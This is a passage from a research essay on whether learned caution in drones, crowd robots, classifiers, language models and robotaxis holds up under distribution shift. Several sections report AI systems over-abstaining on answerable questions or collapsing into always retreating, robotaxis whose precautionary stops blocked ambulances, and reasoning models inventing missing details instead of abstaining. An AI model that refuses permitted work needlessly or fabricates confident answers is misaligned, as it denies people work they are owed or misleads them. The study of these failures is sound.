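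The planner then adds up two costs. One is the shortfall from a target speed, and the other is P times the square of the speed, times a weight. In a simplified example with a target of 4 m/s and a weight of 1, the total cost at speed v is

$$(4 - v) + P v^2$$

Going slightly faster reduces task cost by 1 unit per m/s and increases collision cost by 2Pv units per m/s. The two balance at v = 0.5/P, so the best speed is 0.5/P or the target speed, whichever is lower. The table uses k = 1.

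| Mean score | Standard deviation | P | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 4.0 m/s (the target) |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2.7 m/s |
| −2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.7 m/s |

The average prediction is the same in every row, so disagreement alone slows the robot. A crash at 0.7 m/s releases about a sixteenth of the energy of a crash at 2.7 m/s. P can't exceed 1, so the best speed can't drop below 0.5 m/s and the robot never stops. If the job required at least 1 m/s, the robot in the bottom row would fail at it while still avoiding dangerous crashes, so task competence would fail before safety.

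This caution can fail in the same way as SPiDR's penalty for disagreement. If all the networks fail to detect the same obstacle, their predictions agree, as in the top row, and the robot drives into it at full speed.

### Gentler collisions during learning

In simulation, the drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s in a space with one cylindrical obstacle. The team ran five experiments of 400 flights each for every setting. With k at 0, the drone finished close to its target speed but collided at high speed along the way. Raising k made the collisions slower, but large values also left the drone short of its target speed at the end.

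Any extra penalty might make a drone fly more slowly and so crash more gently. To test this, the team replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone worse at its task and no safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but substantially worse at its task. Putting more weight on collisions didn't make training safer. This comparison is the most useful result in the study, because it suggests that the benefit came from slowing down in particular places.

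The real drone had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the learning algorithm treated each takeover as a collision. Over five complete experiments per setting, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with k = 2 than with k = 0, especially at higher speeds. With k = 2, it also took longer to approach the target speed and performed worse at the end of training.

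The model car, which had a target speed of 1.2 m/s, had real collisions. With k = 1 it had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with k = 0, at similar driving speeds. By the end, both versions completed almost 70 percent of their runs without a collision. The team ran only two experiments per setting, so the 13 percent difference could easily be due to chance.

All of these results concern collisions during learning. The surroundings stayed the same throughout and were unfamiliar only because the robot had not learned them yet. The team did not freeze the trained policies and test them in a new room, so the experiments don't show whether the robots would stay cautious under a distribution shift.

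Later work on the same idea had the same focus. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put it in the form of a CMDP by adding an uncertainty penalty to the cost, much as SPiDR later did. After each training episode they adjusted the weight of the penalty, κ:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \kappa + \alpha\,(\text{cost} - \text{budget})$$

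where α sets the size of the adjustment. An agent that is under budget therefore becomes less cautious, which uses up its slack, as tuning SPiDR's penalty did.

### A test in an unfamiliar building

A year after the drone study, some of the same researchers ran a test closer to the missing one. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) trained collision predictors on about 53,000 short movements of a real model car in one building. They then tested the predictors on about 29,000 recorded movements from another building with different hallways, floors and walls. A predictor could call for a human whenever its cautious estimate of the time to a collision was less than 2 seconds. The researchers assumed that the human would always prevent the crash.

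| Predictor | Crashes averted, car autonomous 90% of the time | Crashes averted, car autonomous 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ensemble | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| Single network | 50.7% | 85.3% |
| Image novelty alone | 7.6% | 23.6% |

The ensemble missed about a third of the crashes when it could call for help 10 percent of the time, and a tenth even when it called for help half the time. It still did better than the single network, but only under the shift, since the methods had performed about equally well on the training data.

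Using image novelty to decide when to call for help worked worse than calling at random. Random calls half the time should avert roughly half the crashes, but calling on the most unusual images averted less than a quarter. A building with a different floor produces unusual images everywhere, and most of them have nothing to do with danger, so caution is useful only when the uncertainty is about the collision itself.

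### Crowds that move differently

Research from 2025 and 2026 reports both task success and collisions under shift. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a 12 m square among 20 pedestrians. The robot predicts where each person will be next and draws a circle around that position, sized by how far off recent predictions were, so the method doesn't need an ensemble of models. Entering a circle adds to the robot's total penalty, which has a limit.

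The researchers compared this robot with two simpler versions that had no cost limit. One also had no circles, while the other received the size of the circles as an input. In one test, a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 m/s, and in another, pedestrians walked in tight groups. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the percentage with a collision.

| Robot | Training conditions | Rushing pedestrians | Groups |
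|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, no cost limit | 92.7 / 7.3 | 74.2 / 25.8 | 71.1 / 28.9 |
| Uncertainty as input only | 94.1 / 5.9 | 77.0 / 23.0 | 83.1 / 16.9 |
| Uncertainty and cost limit | 96.9 / 2.9 | 87.2 / 12.8 | 94.1 / 5.7 |

The two percentages in each cell add up to almost 100, so nearly every unsuccessful run ended in a collision. Task competence and safety failed together, and the measurements could hardly have shown anything else unless the robot had started running out of time.

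The most cautious robot barely slowed down under the shift. Its successful runs averaged 17.5 seconds in training conditions and 18.3 seconds with rushing pedestrians. The robot without uncertainty averaged 12.9 seconds in training conditions, so most of the extra caution was already there before the shift, as longer and slower routes around people. This caution is closer to ordinary slack than to the drone's slowing down in unfamiliar places.

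Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested this method under harder shifts. The method's collision rate rose from 2.7 percent in training conditions to 26.8 percent when streams of people crossed the robot's path, and to 30.1 percent when most pedestrians sped up partway through a run. Their own version uses ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where predictions are worst, and is trained to improve its worst episodes instead of the average one. It collided less often in the same two tests, at 21.4 and 24.3 percent, but those rates were still about ten times its 2.2 percent in training conditions.

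Each region is supposed to contain the pedestrian's next position 90 percent of the time. Ten seconds into the runs with crossing streams, the circles contained it only 52 percent of the time and the ellipses 74 percent. Ten seconds later, both were back to about 90 percent. The regions grow only after predictions have gone wrong, so the warning lags behind a change in the crowd. The designers also capped the size of the regions, which makes them more likely to miss the pedestrian's next position when prediction errors are large.

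ORCA, an older system that follows hand-written avoidance rules, failed quite differently in the same crossing streams. Its success rate fell from 64.5 to 16.2 percent, with over half of its runs timing out, but its collision rate barely changed, from 31.3 to 29.8 percent. The shift made ORCA much less competent without making it more dangerous, although its collision rate would have exceeded any sensible budget from the start.

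Whether competence or safety fails first can also depend on the kind of shift, even for the same models. *ControlledShifts* (2026) tested programs that predict vehicles' paths. In unfamiliar environments, the predicted paths became less accurate but collided less often. A shift toward scenes with more hidden danger had the smallest effect on a standard accuracy measure but caused the largest increase in collisions.

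### When the networks agree and are wrong

Crowd robots can compare each prediction with what happened a moment later, but an ensemble's only warning sign is disagreement among its members. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested how well this disagreement reveals a hazard that is absent from the training data. A simulated car learned from 1,000 safe drives, none of which entered the danger zone. With an alarm threshold set using only familiar data, a filter based on the ensemble's disagreement recognized 95 percent of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43 percent.

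They also had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They did not deliberately change the test conditions, so the main problem was gaps in the training data.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| With uncertainty that includes ordinary noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

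Adding uncertainty cut failures by a third, mostly by turning them into unfinished attempts. The last filter treated noise, which more data wouldn't reduce, as a lack of knowledge. It prevented only slightly more failures than the better filter but left more than three times as many attempts unfinished.

*Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026), a study of robot boats that map oil spills, gives the clearest case of confident error. An ensemble estimates the spill from the boats' measurements, and its uncertainty helps decide where the boats go next. In the training data, typically 22 percent of the measured spots were on the spill. The boats that followed the deep networks gathered over the spill and took 49 to 82 percent of their measurements there. The ensemble's error grew, even at spots the boats had already measured, while its average uncertainty fell. A vehicle that slows down when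 this uncertainty is high would have sped up as its map got worse.

A safety margin proportional to uncertainty gives little protection against confident errors, because it shrinks to zero as the uncertainty does. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) keeps a robot away from obstacles by a margin equal to its uncertainty times a fixed ratio. The ratio is the largest error per unit of uncertainty found in familiar data. Suppose an error of 0.3 m usually comes with an uncertainty of 0.1, which gives a ratio of 3. A single point with the same error but an uncertainty of 0.001 would raise the ratio to 300, and the robot would stay 30 m away from every obstacle whenever its uncertainty was 0.1. Yun and Azizan therefore remove such outliers before computing the ratio. This keeps the robot usable, but it leaves the margin too small when the robot is confident and wrong.

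Disagreement is also unlikely to reveal an obstacle that none of the networks can see. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a drone that is meant to slow down when the five members of its ensemble disagree. In simulated forests, it crashed on 72.2 percent of 180 missions. Its camera covers only 73 degrees, and across Lee's tests more than a quarter of the policies' decisions sent the drone in a direction it couldn't see or had no valid depth reading for. Adding a separate shield, which uses no learning and remembers obstacles for 15 seconds, cut crashes to 22.2 percent. Successes rose from 21.1 to 52.2 percent and timeouts from 2.8 to 23.3 percent, so a large share of the crashes were replaced by missions that ran out of time.

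### Caution that somebody designed

Engineers put the caution into all of these robots. Kahn and colleagues chose to add k standard deviations and to square the speed, so it is unsurprising that their robots slow down when the networks disagree. This is little evidence of what an agent trained without such a term would do, and the comparisons suggest that it would do worse. The drones with k at 0 crashed at higher speeds, and Yao and colleagues' robot without uncertainty or a cost limit had twice as many collisions among rushing pedestrians as the full version. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how restraint generalizes by default, and they count little against the asymmetry claim. Systems that become cautious without an uncertainty estimate would be stronger evidence.

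The designed cases are more useful for predicting how deployed machines will behave, because those machines include whatever caution their engineers added. The designers also didn't have to list the places where a robot should slow down. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle that drove about 3.3 km at an average of 6.2 m/s and slowed for ditches, tall grass and narrow gaps between trees. It changed speed entirely because of learned uncertainty about how it would move. The run didn't measure how many crashes the slowing prevented.

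Like Kwon and colleagues' shield, caution designed into a robot still depends on something learned, because the robot's uncertainty has to rise when its predictions get worse. Kahn and colleagues warned in 2017 that overly optimistic estimates could lead to catastrophic failures and overly pessimistic ones to a robot that is "perpetually scared". The first error makes safety fail while the robot is still moving at full speed, and the second makes competence fail first.

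## Image classifiers and language models that fall back on a default answer

The drone and the model car slowed down because engineers had given them an uncertainty estimate. Some neural networks behave cautiously on unfamiliar inputs even without such an estimate, because their outputs drift toward a default answer.

In 2023 the prevailing belief was that networks behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, often with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs grew stranger, a network's outputs tended to approach a single constant answer, close to the best one it could have given without any input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

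$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct output for training example i, N is the number of examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. A forecaster with no information about the day's weather does something similar by always giving the long-run chance of rain.

The best constant depends on the loss. For an ordinary image classifier, which outputs a probability for each class, the best constant is each class's share of the training data, so 10 percent each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number under squared error, it is the average of the training values. Some networks also predict how far off their number may be, and their best constant has a spread as wide as that of the whole dataset. The predicted spread grew on strange inputs, which helps rule out the possibility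 that such inputs simply shrink every output toward zero.

### How a weak signal leaves the default

Each layer of a network computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the layer's input, W its weights, b a fixed bias, and σ a simple function. Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training images. A heavily rotated or noisy image contains less of those patterns, so Wφ is smaller. The signal shrinks further at each layer, until the biases make up most of the output. Since the biases don't depend on the input, the network gives nearly the same output for all such images.

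Suppose a ten-class classifier gives "cat" a score of 6 and every other class a score of 0, so the probability of "cat" is about 98 percent. If the signal weakens until the "cat" score is 1, the probability drops to 23 percent. At a score of 0, the probability is 10 percent, the same as for every other class.

This explains why the output becomes constant. To check whether that constant is a good one, Kang and colleagues computed what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. For classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They also proved that in a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. The bias therefore matches the optimal constant only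 if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

### Eight datasets and two exceptions

The team trained networks on eight datasets. Seven contained images of subjects such as everyday objects, animals, faces and skin lesions. The tests for these seven used sketches, blurred faces, lesions from patients in other countries, and unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. The eighth dataset contained Amazon reviews, and its test used reviews by different users.

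The team measured how much each test set differed from the training set by training a simple classifier to tell their inputs apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The team also measured the distance between each network's outputs and its best constant output. Across the datasets, this distance shrank as the score rose.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score has limits. A test set made up of only one kind of training image would be easy to distinguish from the training set, but the network would probably handle it well. For the Amazon reviews, they also strengthened the shift by keeping only reviews that the model misclassified. Networks are often less sure of the examples they get wrong, so this selection may account for some of the drift on those reviews.

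There were two exceptions. Adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool a classifier, pushed a digit classifier's outputs away from the constant, and the internal signals grew stronger. Speckled noise did the same to a network that estimates age from faces. Its estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Drift toward the constant seems to require a shift that removes familiar patterns, and the network can stay as confident as ever when a shift adds a misleading pattern, much as a blurred staircase fooled PROOF's gate.

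### An option to abstain

Drift produces caution only if the default is a cautious action. To test this, the team gave networks the option of declining to classify an image. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, a guess made without looking at the image is worth on average

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

One network learned to predict the reward for each of the eleven choices (the ten classes and abstaining), and the agent took the choice with the highest prediction. As pictures of cars became noisier, the predicted rewards for all ten classes drifted toward −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stayed near 0, so the agent abstained more often. A classifier trained only to name the right class almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label.

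On four datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's lead grew as the images became less familiar. Its rewards came fairly close to those of an ideal comparison system whose confidence had been adjusted using the unfamiliar images. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent.

If right answers count as return and wrong ones as cost, the ordinary classifier loses competence and safety together, since every right answer it loses becomes a wrong one. The reward predictor instead abstains in many of the cases it no longer gets right, which is closer to competence failing first. This is stronger evidence against the asymmetry claim than the drone example, because the agent never trained on strange images and had no separate measure of strangeness. However, its designers chose to let it abstain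 and to penalize mistakes heavily.

### Changing the payoff

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L instead of 4, a blind guess among ten equally common classes is worth 0.1 − 0.9L. When L is below 1/9, this value is positive and the same drift leads to guessing. The value of a guess also depends on the mix of classes. If one class makes up 90 percent of the training images, always guessing that class is worth 0.9 − 0.1L.

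| Cost of a wrong answer | Blind guess, ten equal classes | Blind guess, one class at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.9 (abstain) | −0.1 (abstain) |
| 4 | −3.5 (abstain) | +0.5 (guess) |
| 1 | −0.8 (abstain) | +0.8 (guess) |
| 0.1 | +0.01 (guess) | +0.89 (guess) |

A guess is reasonable under the designer's scoring if it earns a positive score on average. It becomes reckless if mistakes do more harm in use than the training penalty reflected, or if the class that was common in training is no longer common.

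The size of the penalty also affects how soon the agent starts abstaining. Suppose the predicted reward for the correct class falls linearly from 1 toward its default. With ten equal classes and a penalty of 4, abstaining becomes the better choice 22 percent of the way to the default. With a penalty of 0.2, the default is −0.08, and the agent keeps answering until the prediction is 93 percent of the way there.

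### Language models that guess or abstain

Some of the same researchers later changed the payoff in an experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*). They finetuned the model, which means they trained it further on a narrower task. They judged how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model handled it before finetuning.

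On multiple-choice questions with four options, a right answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess scored −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed at random if abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained if abstaining scored 0.

On unfamiliar inputs, a finetuned language model drifts toward the best constant answer for the *unfamiliar* examples in its finetuning data, which may differ from the best constant answer for all the finetuning examples. In one test, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, and the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved toward an even split between B and C. In another, the label for unfamiliar trivia questions was "I don't know", and the model learned to give that reply when a question was unfamiliar. When the same proportion of "I don't know" labels were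 spread over questions regardless of familiarity, the model's "I don't know" replies no longer tracked how familiar a question was.

Most benchmarks favor guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular ones grade answers as simply right or wrong and give abstention no credit. If a wrong answer instead costs L, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

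$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L at 4, this gives the 80 percent threshold from the image experiment. With L at 0, any guess is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues then asked four leading models from 2025 4,326 factual questions, stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it attempted.

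Unanswerable questions are a harder test. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 of them, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger Llama models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing details, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning.

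This resembles the asymmetry claim, since skill improved while restraint weakened, but the cause was a change in training, not a shift in the conditions of use. Later work agrees with these results more on reasoning than on size. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models abstained worse than their counterparts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better.

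Drift probably offers little protection here because the dog question looks like many answerable questions about doses. It is unanswerable only because it leaves out the dog's weight, and its wording doesn't necessarily weaken the model's internal signals.

Models often do detect that something is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared each model's preference for answering with its preference for abstaining before it produced a word. Unanswerable questions shifted the balance toward abstaining, but the models still favored answering 27 percent of them. Components that promote answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small added program that read these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage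 points more often than the models' own preferences did.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes research that found a different default in Claude, an Anthropic model. Claude declined unfamiliar questions unless circuits for "known entities" overrode the refusal, which they sometimes did wrongly. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but both findings suggest that wrong answers can come from failing to act on uncertainty as well as from not detecting it.

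### Abstaining too much

Training can also push a model too far toward abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, some of them unanswerable. After finetuning with a method called Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model declined 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 percent. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent.

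The model had lost little of its knowledge. It was right on 52.2 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 50.3 percent for the original model. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the supplied documents don't contain the answer, but the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. This mismatch was part of the reason the model abstained too often and its task competence fell.

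In the extreme case, a model always abstains. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback. In a maze where the agent could always retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach, standard training with c at 0.4 soon produced an agent that retreated every time. With c at 0.1, the agent stopped using the fallback.

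The collapse happens because the agent learns only from outcomes it still produces. When it retreats 99.9 percent of the time, only one run in a thousand can show it anything better, and the updates become correspondingly small. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log\big(1-p_{\text{error}}\big)$$

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the pressure to succeed stays strong even when success is rare.

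They used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a sentence in each prompt that set how cautious the model should be. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The problems the model declined to answer were mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

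The caution also transferred to AbstentionBench, whose questions cover subjects such as history and medicine. More cautious prompts raised the F1 score for abstention, which penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, from 0.472 to 0.677. A standard model of similar size scored 0.590. This is evidence that learned caution can generalize beyond its training subject, but it doesn't show whether skill at answering transferred equally well.

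### Policies that act many times

Kang and colleagues' 2023 study left open how drift affects agents that make a series of decisions. A classifier can abstain and do nothing more, but a driving policy has to keep producing steering and speed commands. If the policy learned by imitating drivers under squared error, the constant output that minimizes its error is the drivers' average action. If those drivers averaged 50 km/h with the wheel straight, drift would send the car straight ahead at 50 km/h, even in a bend.

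A model trained on other data could default to staying stopped. *MOON* (2026) cites an "inertia problem" in learned driving, in which a policy that receives its own speed as an input learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. A car that stays stopped for this reason fails at its task first, and whether it is safe depends on where it stopped.

*DeRail* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It replaced the camera images of simulated robot arms with a constant average image. Success fell to nearly zero, although the objects hardly changed position between trials. Some movements became erratic, some repeated in a nearly fixed direction, and some became much smaller. Drift toward an average action might explain the repeated and small movements, but not the erratic ones. *DeRail* didn't compare the movements with the average action or count collisions, so it shows that the robots lost competence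 but not whether they were safe.

The arms also often failed to stop when told to "remain still" partway through a task, even after finetuning on that instruction. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to continue the grasp, as it had in training.

Arora and colleagues tested a trained fallback in Minesweeper, a game of many decisions in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. They trained the model on puzzles that take 8 turns and tested it on 500 new ones that take 12. They counted it as a fallback when the model avoided every mine but did not finish the puzzle.

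| Training | Solved | Hit a mine |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| New method, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| Standard method, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding the fallback improved both safety and success, possibly because careful play leads to positions that are easier to finish. Without that reward, errors became more frequent late in the game, when a risky move still had some chance of winning and a safe one earned nothing. The standard method collapsed again, producing an agent that never solved a puzzle or hit a mine. Unlike a car in a bend, an agent playing Minesweeper can evidently make no progress without causing harm.

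## Vehicles and robots that stop when they are unsure

Whether a vehicle or robot can safely stop when it is unsure depends on what is happening around it. A robotaxi that halts in an intersection may avoid hitting anyone but still block an ambulance. A Minesweeper player doesn't have this problem because the board doesn't change while they wait.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle's standard fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state it enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. A level 3 system can prompt a human to take over, but a level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, so its software decides when and where to stop.

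The definition is broad enough that a car could meet it in a parking space or, arguably, in the middle of a lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard for the stopped state. He also distinguishes the minimal risk condition from a pause. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably level 3, because it still needs a person to resolve the problem.

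A power cut in San Francisco tested three parts of Waymo's robotaxi service: the cars, which decide when to ask for help; the remote workers, who answer; and the managers, who can order the whole fleet to park.

### The San Francisco stoppage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, the car first requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may proceed, and it stays where it is until it receives an answer.

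Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 PM, the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

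Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, or almost two per car. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

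The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, that would be fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings. The true figure is lower, because the count of long stops includes those caused by traffic jams and other drivers.

So the cars mostly had the skill they needed. The problem was a confirmation step that Waymo says it added as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars. Waymo told the city that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That ratio can work well as long as cars need help at different times, but a blackout affects all the cars in an area at once.

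A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the operators can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long, but at 70 the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach an operator. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help themselves. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the event, and suggested that poor management of the queue could have made the delays keep growing.

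### What the blockage did to other people

Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reported from videos on social media. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports in its account of a March 2026 public hearing that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

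Waymo is more reserved in its filing, where it declines to speculate about the experience of first responders and mentions only two cars that they had to move by hand. The two accounts are compatible, since a car can delay an ambulance without anyone having to move it. But the city's account is better evidence about the harm because its own crews were delayed.

The cars lost much of their task competence, stranding passengers and leading Waymo to suspend the service. But Waymo said they crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, and the city's account of the hearing lists no collisions. This was a competence-first failure if only collisions count as safety harms, but a joint failure if blocked ambulances also count, because the cars caused that harm by stopping.

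For a long time, official statistics could not have shown that second drawback. According to an earlier CPUC document, robotaxi companies reported collisions, citations and even pickups more than 18 inches from the curb, but not detailed information about stoppages. The two-minute measure in Waymo's filing comes from a 2024 commission decision.

Engineers designed these cars to wait, as they did the cautious drone and model car, so the stoppage is weak evidence about the asymmetry claim. It does show that a cautious rule that works well for one car can become harmful when hundreds of cars follow it at the same time.

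### What changed afterward

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests and, the company says, navigate "more decisively". In effect, Waymo has removed some caution to make the fleet more reliable. That seems reasonable given the 7,000 crossings, but a car that crosses without confirmation loses whatever protection the check provided, and Waymo hasn't published how often operators told a car not to go.

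At the March hearing, Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives gave no numbers and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software.

Regulators have moved more slowly. In January 2026, the CPUC ordered companies to answer questions about the stoppage, and Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said after the outage that it was developing rules for remote operators, according to CBT News. The firmest new requirement comes from a 2024 state law, which set a July 1, 2026 deadline for companies to have a hotline that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds, compared with the more than 50 minutes the dispatcher waited in December.

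Smaller stoppages continued in 2026. On March 1, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. On July 4, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Nobody reported injuries. The cars with empty batteries also blocked the road, but they stopped for lack of power and not as a precaution, as the cars in December had.

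More such cases are likely. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo is expanding to at least 15 US cities and that its cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for.

### The Cruise pullover

A car that stops in a lane is in the way, but pulling over can be worse, as an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows.

A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, which the company described as unavoidable. According to Fortune (2024), the car stopped after detecting her, but its software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and severely injured her. Cruise gave the same explanation when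 it released the findings of a law firm it had hired to investigate.

The pullover was the fallback, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic, and it would have been sensible after a light scrape on the side. Here, the car was already stopped, which was the safest state available, and the fallback made it move. Staying still would have blocked a lane, but moving did far more harm.

Cruise then recalled its software because a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was (Insurance Journal, 2023). By then, California had suspended the company's permit for driverless cars, and Cruise had halted its operations nationwide. The company had also failed at first to tell some regulators that its car had dragged the woman.

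A single error made competence and safety fail together. The software misidentified what had happened, and safety depended on getting that right. The case doesn't fit the asymmetry claim well, since the car wasn't skillfully continuing its trip at the woman's expense. But it does weaken the hope that a fallback will protect people once the rest of the system is unreliable. Choosing between staying and pulling over requires perception, and the unusual event that triggers the fallback can also corrupt that perception.

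No fixed rule about clearing the lane would have worked for both companies' cars. Clearing it would have helped in the blackout, but the woman under the Cruise car would have been safer if the car had stayed put. Smith's floor for the minimal risk condition would therefore have to account for what is around and under the car, as well as where it is on the road.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds can stop even if they have no rule for asking for help. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

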